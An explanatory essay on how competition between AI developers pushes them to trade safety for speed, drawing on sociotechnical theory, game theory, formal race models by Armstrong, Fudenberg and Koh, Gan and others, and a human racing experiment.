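# How competition and incentives shape the development of AI

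## What it means to treat AI development as a sociotechnical system

Artificial intelligence (AI) development is the research, engineering and investment that go into building machines that can do work that otherwise requires human thought. A handful of companies, usually called frontier developers, train today's most capable general-purpose models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff do capability research, which aims to make models able to do more, and safety work, which aims to make models less likely to cause harm and includes testing them before release. Both draw on the same budgets and computers.

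AI developers depend on many other groups. Investors supply money and expect a return. Chip makers supply processors, and universities train researchers and reward them for publishing. Customers choose between competing models. Governments fund, buy and regulate AI, and they worry about falling behind other governments. Rivalry drives much of what these groups want from AI and how soon they want it, and it becomes a race when part of the reward depends on finishing before rivals.

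A sociotechnical system is a set of people, organisations, rules and machines that work together and whose parts nobody can understand or change in isolation. To call AI development a sociotechnical system is to say that even a complete description of the algorithms and chips would not show why developers released a model when they did or how much they tested it first.

### The coal mines

The idea of a sociotechnical system comes from a study of coal mining. In *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, Trist and Bamforth (1951) examined what happened when mines brought in machinery that worked along one long face of coal. Under the older method, small groups of miners had organised themselves and seen a whole task through. The longwall method split up both the task and the groups. Trist and Bamforth found that safety and output had both depended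 on those groups, which engineers had not counted as part of the equipment. They concluded that managers should design the machinery and the working arrangements together, with neither subordinate to the other.

In later fieldwork, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared mining methods at several levels of mechanisation, treating each production unit as a "socio-technical system". Some teams had recombined the separate parts of the job into a whole task. Their members each had several skills, could swap shifts and carry on with whatever task came next, and split a common pay packet equally. The teams working the machinery could be organised in more than one way.

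A coal face is much smaller than an industry, so the analogy is limited. But AI development also depends on how people organise their work, as well as on equipment. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) noted that an organisation now spends weeks discussing its results and deciding what to do next. An AI system that fed its output straight back into its own improvement would need milliseconds. Keeping people involved in these decisions is a safety measure, but it takes time that a developer in a race is short of.

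### Does technology follow a path of its own?

The social shaping of technology is the view that developers make choices at every step, often without noticing, and that other choices would have led to other machines. Technological determinism, an older family of claims, makes social influences secondary by holding that technology develops by an internal logic and society adapts to the result. Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner, two of its best-known theorists, wrote about technology almost as though it were an agent and people simply followed. When a later generation of sociologists and historians studied the records of particular inventions, they found people with interests and rival designs, and many dead ends, but no such agent.

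The historian Thomas Hughes added to the dispute by arguing that people's control over a technology changes with time, an idea he called technological momentum. People can steer a young technology fairly freely, but changing course gets harder as they invest in it, train for it and build their towns around it. Once Americans had spread their cities out to suit the car, for example, it was hard to return to dense cities built for pedestrians.

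Missile guidance is a good test of these views because progress there looked so regular, with each generation of missiles landing closer to its target than the last. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie followed guidance technology through a succession of weapons and argued that this improvement was neither natural nor inevitable. How much accuracy a military wants depends on its plans for war, because striking an enemy's buried silo requires much more accuracy than striking a city. Somebody has to argue for those plans and pay for them.

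According to MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), missile accuracy kept improving partly because people believed it would. Some people thought accurate missiles were dangerous, since they might make a nuclear first strike attractive. Many of them felt unable to object because they assumed that greater accuracy was coming anyway and that no arms control agreement could stop it, and their silence helped make the improvement possible.

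MacKenzie's clearest illustration is from supercomputers, where we can see how the forecast shaped the design. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, the industry broadly agreed on how fast speeds would rise, for example tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA10 told MacKenzie that it had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert expected better components to provide a factor of four, so the designer used enough processors in parallel to supply the remaining factor of 2.5. The forecast came true because engineers treated it as a specification. They also had reason not to aim higher, since a more ambitious target would have meant more risk and a higher price.

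Believing in a technology is not enough to produce it. MacKenzie says that many confident predictions fail and that the material world helps determine which patterns can last. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who was then directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in February 2025 that the basic insights about training neural networks came long before they had much effect, because computing was not yet cheap enough. Once it was, he said, any doctoral student could experiment, and somebody was bound to find what worked. More intense rivalry would not have brought the breakthrough forward by decades.

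Dafoe also compared AI's scaling laws, the regularities that let developers predict a model's performance from its size and the computing used to train it, with Moore's law, the steady rise in the number of components on a chip. MacKenzie's argument applies better to how much computing developers buy each year than to how much a model improves for a given amount of computing. Developers choose how much computing to buy, partly based on what they expect their rivals to buy, but the improvement they get from it is a fact about data and algorithms that they cannot simply decide to change.

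### Competition as the mechanism

People make the choices that shape technology, yet its long-run trends look as though nobody chose them. Dafoe published an explanation in 2015 and discussed it again in the interview. Dafoe observed that scholars who study inventions close up tend to find choice, while those who study centuries tend to find determinism. They may both be right at their own scale, but those who find determinism still need to explain what produces it. Dafoe's explanation is military and economic competition. Any society may decline to adopt a new technology, but if another adopts it and gains wealth or power, the rest must follow or lose resources to it.

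The main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and, in Dafoe's telling, paid them not to make guns. The arrangement lasted about two centuries. In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry arrived from the United States with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to come back with more. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Britain's electricity supply is a less dramatic example, which Dafoe took from Hughes. Local power stations suited British ideas of local self-government, and they survived until the pressures of war made their extra cost too much to bear and Britain built a national grid.

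Dafoe says he chose Japan because it is an unusually clear case. Competition eventually prevailed there, but only after some two hundred years, largely because the sea made Japan hard to invade. A society making decisions about AI would want to know how long competition might take to prevail.

Milner and Solstad's statistical study of the same idea, *Technological Change and the International System*, argues that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion by other countries, so more competition among states means faster adoption. In contrast, *No True Scotland*, an essay by the newsletter writer criticalmaas, collects cases of premodern societies whose technologies diverged in surprising ways and takes them as a sign that more paths are viable than we naively assume. The essay leaves open how far these cases apply to the modern era. They may not apply much, because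 Dafoe's mechanism works through contact between rivals. Premodern societies often had little such contact, whereas AI developers read each other's papers the day they appear.

Competition can act in two ways. The first is anticipation, in which people foresee what a rival would do to them and change course before it happens. Dafoe compares this to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers reject a bad wing without crashing an aircraft. The second is weeding out, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Cautious organisations keep their principles but shrink, and less cautious ones replace them.

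Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, based *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) on the second idea. Natural selection requires variation, a way for traits to carry over from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread, but it does not require genes. Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet these conditions, and that competition between companies and between militaries will select among them. The systems that spread would be those that help their owners win, whether or not anyone would have chosen their other traits.

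If companies are acting on what they expect rivals to do, better information about those rivals could ease the pressure, because some of the fear may be mistaken. If competition is weeding out careful companies, persuading the head of one company achieves little, because a less scrupulous company picks up the business. Executives citing their rivals when they make decisions would be evidence of anticipation, while careful firms losing ground would be evidence of selection. Among frontier developers, anticipation looks like the stronger force so far, since half a dozen firms over a decade gives little scope for selection. There may be more scope for it among projects and managers inside the firms, and among models, which developers replace every few months.

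### Structural risk and the prisoner's dilemma

Discussions of AI risk have usually divided it into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both labels lead people to focus on the last step before the harm. They added a third category, structural risk, which arises from the situation people are in. A risk is structural if it would have stayed about the same had one person behaved differently. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

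Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash purely an accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. So the crash was an accident that also had a structural cause. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure. The labels "accident" and "structural" overlap, so it is probably best to use them as questions to ask about any one disaster.

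Part of that pressure is what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. Krueger applied the term to human extinction, using the example of a system that would earn its developer a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths. If the developer employs 5,000 people, its staff account for 0.005 of them. The rest is a hazard externality, danger that falls on others and that the developer therefore has little commercial reason to count.

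A small game shows what happens when two such developers compete. Suppose they share a market worth 8. If both are careful, or both go fast, each gets 4. If only one goes fast, it gets 7 and the other gets 1. Each developer that goes fast also causes expected harm worth 10, of which 2 falls on itself, 2 on its rival and 6 on the public. Each cell in the table lists what developer A ends up with, then what B ends up with.

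| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| **A goes fast** | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B is careful, A does better by going fast (5 against 4). If B goes fast, A still does better by going fast (0 against −1). B faces the same choice, so both go fast and get 0, when they could have had 4 each by being careful. The public, which isn't a player in the game, loses 12. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by defecting (here, going fast) whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected.

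Unilateral restraint, where one developer slows down while its rival stays free to go fast, is also hard to keep up. If one developer turns careful from the bottom right-hand cell, where both go fast, its payoff drops from 0 to −1 and its rival's rises from 0 to 5. A rule that binds both developers can remove the incentive to go fast. Going fast brings a developer 3 more from the market but loses it 2 through harm to itself, a net gain of 1, so any fine above 1 makes being careful the better choice whatever the rival does.

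Whether real developers face payoffs in this order is an empirical question. A company that expects to lose customers after an accident already bears more of the harm than the table assumes, and if it bore more than 3 of the 10, it would be careful even without a fine. Real companies also face the same rivals repeatedly, so each can reward or punish what the other did last time.

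## How a race between developers trades safety for speed

The game between two careful or fast developers took its payoffs as given and left out how many rivals a developer has, what it knows about them, and how much safety it must give up to gain a little speed. A series of formal models adds these factors. The modelers chose most of the numbers rather than measuring them in real companies, so the models can show what follows from an assumption but not whether it is true. The models differ on two points that matter in practice: whether it helps to know what rivals can do, and whether rivals slow down when one developer does.

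### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the first of these models. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI, which works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

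In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level, s, and one of them lowers its own by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

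With µ = 1.5 and an enmity of 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.75 and run a 25% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.3 and run a 70% chance. Adding teams raises the danger because each team wins less often, so its own cut in safety is less likely to cause a disaster, but the cut still improves its chances of winning by as much as before. A larger µ makes the race safer because capability then decides more of the outcome and a team gains less by cutting safety.

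Armstrong and colleagues then let each team learn its own capability, and after that everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at µ = 1.5:

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 70% | 0% | 40% |
| Their own capability | 50% | 75% | 33% | 58% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 75% | 30% | 54% |

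In every column, the race is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Teams without this information cannot react in either way.

Adding teams raises the chance of disaster everywhere in this table, but it can lower the chance under other settings. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. This happens because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

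Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that the case in which developers know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities was close to the real situation, since research groups knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build. That case describes today's developers less well, because they can predict much of how a larger training run will turn out and can test each other's released models.

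The results depend heavily on the simplifying assumptions that the highest score always wins and that teams choose their safety level only once. The first makes even a tiny lead very valuable, and the second means no team can respond to a rival's choice.

### Joining a race that is not worth winning

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe but delays it. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

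Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical market size, the number of firms above which the expected value to them of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative. Firms still race above that number because, as Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

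An example with invented numbers shows how joining a dangerous race can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe whoever causes it, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Building AGI is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival is going ahead anyway, a firm that stays out can expect −0.4 × 200 = −80. If it joins as the rival's equal, it has a 50% chance of being the one to build AGI and can expect 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 − 80 = −50. This generously assumes that joining adds no risk, but in this example joining would still be better than staying out unless it raised the chance of catastrophe above 52%.

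This may help explain why some company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while still investing billions in it. Bueno de Mesquita argues that a firm can want industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because they free it from pressure to sacrifice safety.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not deter racing. All the rivals share the danger, so it appears in all their payoffs and cancels out when each decides when to deploy. Likewise, in the invented example, if the catastrophe is a loss of 2,000 instead of 200, staying out is worth −800 and joining is worth −770, so joining is still better by 30.

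The cancellation holds only if the firm's own choice has no effect on the risk. If joining raised the chance of catastrophe by even one percentage point, the firm would stay out whenever a catastrophe would cost more than about 3,000. The decision therefore depends heavily on how much each developer thinks it can change the overall risk. If a developer believes its choice will barely affect when AGI arrives or how risky it is, it has little reason to hold back, however bad it thinks the outcome could be.

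In the model, more resources always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also make it safer, since each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability research. Above the critical market size, the effect on safety reverses.

### Racing, pacing, or either

Real developers can change speed at any time and respond to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do both. At every moment, each firm picks a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and in society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g that is less than 1. There is no danger while the better of the two firms' models stays at or below the threshold. Once that model exceeds it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

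In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh asked when the firms would race and when they would choose pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the values in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, profits grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1 if both firms race and at 0.5 if both pace, meaning they keep level with the safety threshold. Racing together therefore adds 0.5 to the growth rate. If the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster, is below 0.5, the two firms are jointly better off racing than pacing, and there is no equilibrium in which both pace forever.

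A firm gives up more profit growth by slowing down if its rival keeps racing. Its own contribution to that growth falls from 2 to 1 while the rival's drag on it stays the same, so it loses growth of 1. If the rate of disaster is between 0.5 and 1, a firm's best reply to a racing rival is to race, so racing together is an equilibrium, and so is pacing together. Above 1, racing together is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. The leader has the most capable model until the rival catches up, so holding that model at the threshold removes the danger until then. In general, the two cut-offs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

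In the middle range, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a firm's best choice depends on what its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a disaster rate of 0.9. When the firms are level at the threshold, pacing is worth 0.40 to each per unit of starting profit, and racing is worth about 0.34. Both would rather pace, but neither can make that happen just by slowing down. In a variant where one firm starts slightly ahead of a rival that always races, the leader gets 0.3396 if it slows until the rival draws level and 0.3448 if it races at once. The firms need a reason to expect restraint from each other more than they need different payoffs.

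Faster safety research widens the range in which firms will pace. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cut-offs drop to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm gains less by outrunning a threshold that is moving quickly. A greater danger also favours pacing, contrary to the result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The results differ because, in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, the leading firm controls how far the best model is above the threshold, so it can lower the risk by stopping.

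Even firms that would pace from a safe starting point will race if they are already far above the threshold, because waiting for it to catch up would mean losing too much growth and spending too long in danger. In the model, safety also improves automatically, without either firm devoting resources to it, so the model can't represent a company that moves people from safety work to its next product.

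### What a month of delay is worth

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated how large the safety benefit of waiting one more month must be for a developer to accept the delay, an amount Gan calls the hurdle. The model covers a dangerous period of development, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety work and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers. Slower development is safer because safety researchers learn more before AI reaches each new level of capability.

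A catastrophe caused by any developer wipes out what all of them stand to gain. If none occurs, each keeps the value of its business and one also wins a prize, commercial leadership. Four quantities determine the hurdle for a racing developer:

- N is the number of developers, here 3.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the amount by which a payoff loses value if it comes a month later. It is 0.25%, or 3% a year.
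- κ (kappa) is the sensitivity of the contest, or how much an early arrival improves a developer's odds of winning the prize. It is 7.5% a month, so a year's head start multiplies the odds against a rival by about 2.5.
- π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, here 0.5.

With three developers and π at 0.5, the prize is worth as much as all three businesses together. If each business is worth 1, the prize is worth 3. A developer with a one-in-three chance of winning expects 1 from its business and 1 from the prize, or 2 in total. Arriving a month sooner saves the developer 0.25% in discounting and raises its chance of winning by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.67 percentage points. With a prize of 3, that increase is worth 0.05, or 2.5% of the 2 it expects. In total, a month saved is worth 2.75% of what the developer expects.

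Against this it sets the danger that its own speed adds, which is only a third of what the industry would add if all three sped up together. The developer will wait only if a third of the industry-wide benefit is more than 2.75%, and the whole benefit must therefore be more than three times that. Gan's formula gives the same result:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%, or about 8.3% a month.

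These percentages measure hazard added up over time. A benefit of 1% means that a month's delay lowers the total hazard by 0.01, which is slightly different from lowering the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point.

A common rule limits every developer at once. When they all slow down, nobody's odds of winning change, and the whole danger counts. The hurdle for a delay is then just r, or 0.25% a month. Racing developers have a hurdle of 8.25%, so they reject any delay that would bring less than 33 times the benefit required under a common rule. Of that 8.25%, discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points, the hazard externality for 0.50 and the contest for the prize for 7.5.

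With two developers and π still at 0.5, the hurdle is 2 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 1 × 0.5 = 4.25%. But removing a developer also removes its business, so the prize becomes a larger share of what remains. If the prize stays at 3 and each business at 1, π rises to 0.6 and the hurdle is 5.0%, the figure Gan reports. Gan's results for different numbers of developers, all with the prize at 3, are as follows.

| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
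|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers racing | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In this table Gan assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers. If each newcomer adds its own danger, developers may do less research as their number grows. Total risk still rose with each added developer in the cases Gan calculated, which covered one to five developers.

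The inputs are all assumptions or judgements. Gan assumed r and π, and took the three developers, the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that chose them by judgement. Gan then set κ so that racing developers would spend 50% of their computing on research, a share that is also assumed. Because κ covers whatever part of the hurdle discounting and the hazard externality don't explain, the contest was bound to account for most of it. The safer conclusion is that those two forces, which together come to 0.75% a month, are much too weak to produce a race as fast and dangerous as the one Gan assumed.

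If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. The contest also accounts for less of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule. Removing the contest first eliminates 69% of that difference, compared with 91% in the 75% case. If the hazard externality is removed first, removing the contest eliminates only 20% of the original difference, compared with 39%. The order matters because the effects of the contest and the externality multiply each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates gives three times as much weight to its gains from speed.

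A developer that spends 0.06% of its computing on capability research has more or less stopped doing that research. The model's recommendation is this drastic partly because it assigns no value to what customers and the public would gain from better AI. When Gan allowed a common rule to delay arrival by at most 12 months, the lowest chance of catastrophe it could achieve was 47%.

These results also depend on safety researchers learning over time. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow development. Gan assumes they learn at a steady rate, however capable the AI models they study are, much as Fudenberg and Koh assume the safety threshold rises by itself. If safety researchers instead learn mostly from the newest models, waiting would help less than either analysis implies.

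A race would also reduce the benefit of better safety research. In Gan's model, a 25% increase in what safety researchers learn each month would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same speed. Instead, they speed up by raising research from 50% to 61% of their computing, and the risk falls only to 66%.

### Does it help to know what rivals can do?

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were safest when they knew least, but Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. In a second version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden from its rival for a fixed time before release. In the middle range of danger, each firm holds back because its rival would respond to a breach by racing. The delay lets a firm race unseen and build a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out.

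Between the two cut-offs, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers used earlier and a constant disaster rate of 0.9 above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a longest tolerable delay of about 0.6 time units in the model. Below the lower cut-off no delay is short enough, and above the upper one pacing can survive any delay.

These findings concern different kinds of information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team learns how strong its rivals are, which chance has already determined. Teams choose only once, so they can't use this information to hold a rival to a commitment. A weak team can only learn that it should gamble, and a leader that its lead is thin. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what a rival has been doing and can respond to it. They also know that they start level, so no firm can get bad news about who is ahead.

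The earlier finding is less general than it looked, even within this kind of model. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replaced the rule that the highest score always wins with one in which a higher score only improves the odds of winning. Their players are states, but the same equations could describe companies. When capabilities are made public, rivals who find they are far apart compete less, while rivals who find they are close cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead was almost enough to decide the race.

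Fudenberg and Koh's version fits AI developers better, because developers release models every few months and can react to each other. The older mechanism probably still operates when a developer learns that a rival has caught up and the two have no understanding to protect. Outside evaluators working inside each company could provide the benefit without the harm if they confirmed that the company was keeping to an agreed pace but didn't publish how capable its unreleased models were. Fudenberg and Koh suggest similar evaluators, but would have them reveal internal progress.

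Gan considered a more radical kind of openness, in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. In the model, this ends the race because nobody can get ahead. Each developer's research also advances the whole industry, so the developer weighs the full danger of moving faster against the full time saved. Developers therefore slow to the pace a common rule would set. Gan notes that in practice developers publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

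### Do rivals follow a developer that slows down?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors will slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off. This would make unilateral restraint much more useful than in the prisoner's dilemma.

Gan's answer is less encouraging. When one of three developers cuts its research to the 0.06% that a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the same limit would bring if it applied to all three.

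A smaller cut may not affect rivals, or may lead them to speed up. When a developer falls back, its rivals become more likely to win the prize, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to slow down. But an extra month's lead may also raise their chances of winning by more than it did before, which encourages them to speed up. In Gan's model, if all N developers start level, the first effect is stronger when the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times one developer's business. With two developers this threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, which is the prize Gan assumed, so rivals do not react to a small cut. With four it is 8, so rivals would speed up if the prize stayed the same.

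In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, the payoffs alone don't determine whether a leader's slowdown will work. It can begin a lasting period of pacing if the rival is willing to pace, but the leader can lose its lead if the rival intends to race regardless. The case for slowing down first is therefore strongest when there are only two serious contenders and each has some reason to think the other would rather pace. With half a dozen frontier developers, Gan's result seems more relevant, and in it a single careful company has only modest influence over the rest.

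Developers also have difficulty committing to a slower pace. In Gan's model, if they all slowed to the pace a common rule would set, each could gain by speeding up again, so they would not keep a promise that nobody could enforce. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set this problem aside when they consider a firm whose commitment is credible.

### When competition raises spending on safety

These models all concern a catastrophe that harms everyone. But many AI failures mainly harm the company that used the AI, and in those cases competition can encourage safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studied one provider that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

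The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safe, then bargains with each business over a fee. The businesses then decide how much further safety training to pay for, and finally how much to sell. More training reduces accidents and so lowers costs.

Tsoy found that the businesses spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole. A business with fewer accidents can sell more, but some of those sales come from its rivals, so the business gains more than the industry does. For two businesses whose products score 0.5 on a scale from 0 (customers can't substitute one for the other) to 1 (the products are identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that a cut in one business's costs is worth a third more to that business than to the industry. Competition for customers raises safety spending here for much the same reason that competition for a prize raised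 speed in Gan's model.

The provider may spend too little on safety. Its safety work benefits every business that uses its AI model, but it is paid only through fees, and bargaining leaves part of the benefit with the businesses. Together they would be willing to pay for more safety, but each negotiates alone. In Tsoy's basic model, accidents also don't directly harm the provider's reputation, so its incentive to spend on safety seems weaker than that of a developer whose name is on the product.

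Even among the businesses, stronger competition can reduce total spending on safety, because it lowers their profits and therefore what they gain from preventing accidents. Tsoy's analysis covers only everyday errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes. A frontier developer could therefore have good commercial reasons to stop its chatbot from giving bad advice, yet neglect a danger that would affect everyone.

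Competition can also make companies wait to deploy AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms deciding when to deploy a risky AI system. In the model, an advantage to moving first can lead firms to deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are more alike. But a firm can also hold back to learn from a rival's experience without sharing the risk, and if enough firms do this, too few enter the market.

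## How people behave when placed in a race

The formal models assume that each developer works out which choice benefits it most and then makes it. Real people may not, even when they face exactly the incentives a model describes. Some evidence on this comes from a laboratory-style experiment, a long-running role-playing game and a survey of experts.

### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a technological race. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so players couldn't plan around a known final round.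 Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Players also earned small amounts in each round. If both played Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both played Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. But if a player who had chosen Unsafe won or tied, they risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, someone who played Unsafe half the time under the 60% maximum had a 30% risk.

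The table gives the points a player could expect from always making the same choice, using the average race length of nine rounds.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, always playing Unsafe is better than always playing Safe, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, it is better to match the rival, much as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. But players could also mix Safe and Unsafe moves, which made a small lead very valuable. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, someone who played Unsafe once against a rival who never did would win by half a step with only a 10% risk of a setback, and could expect about 99 points.

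### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses before collecting any data. They predicted that people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also predicted that a person's appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice of six coin-flip gambles, would be related to how often that person played Unsafe.

The data supported neither hypothesis. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished the experiment, and the main analysis covers 2,888 choices that 338 people made from the second round onwards. Participants played Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they raced. Yet for a pair who always played Unsafe, raising the risk from 60% to 90% would have cut each player's expected earnings by three-quarters.

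The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Its members played Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is barely statistically significant in a direct comparison, and it is not significant in regressions that allow for age, sex, nationality and appetite for risk. Besides their risk level, the groups also differed in when they were recruited and in nationality. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group.

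Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which people imitate strategies that earn more. When imitation strongly favours the better earners, the model predicts mostly Unsafe play at 10% and 60% and almost none at 90%. It comes close to the real results only if earnings barely affect which strategies spread and people often switch strategies at random. The researchers chose the model's strategies after seeing the data, so even a good fit would not have been an independent test.

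### What seemed to matter instead

After finding no support for either hypothesis, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to do what their opponent had just done. In the fullest regression, when a player in a roughly level race has just played Safe, their odds of playing Unsafe next are about 1.8 times as high if the opponent has just played Unsafe. This would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

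This pattern is weaker in the preregistered type of regression, which allows for some pairs playing Unsafe more than others throughout. The odds are then only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses the usual significance threshold (p = 0.057). Some of what looks like a response to the opponent may therefore be a lasting difference between pairs.

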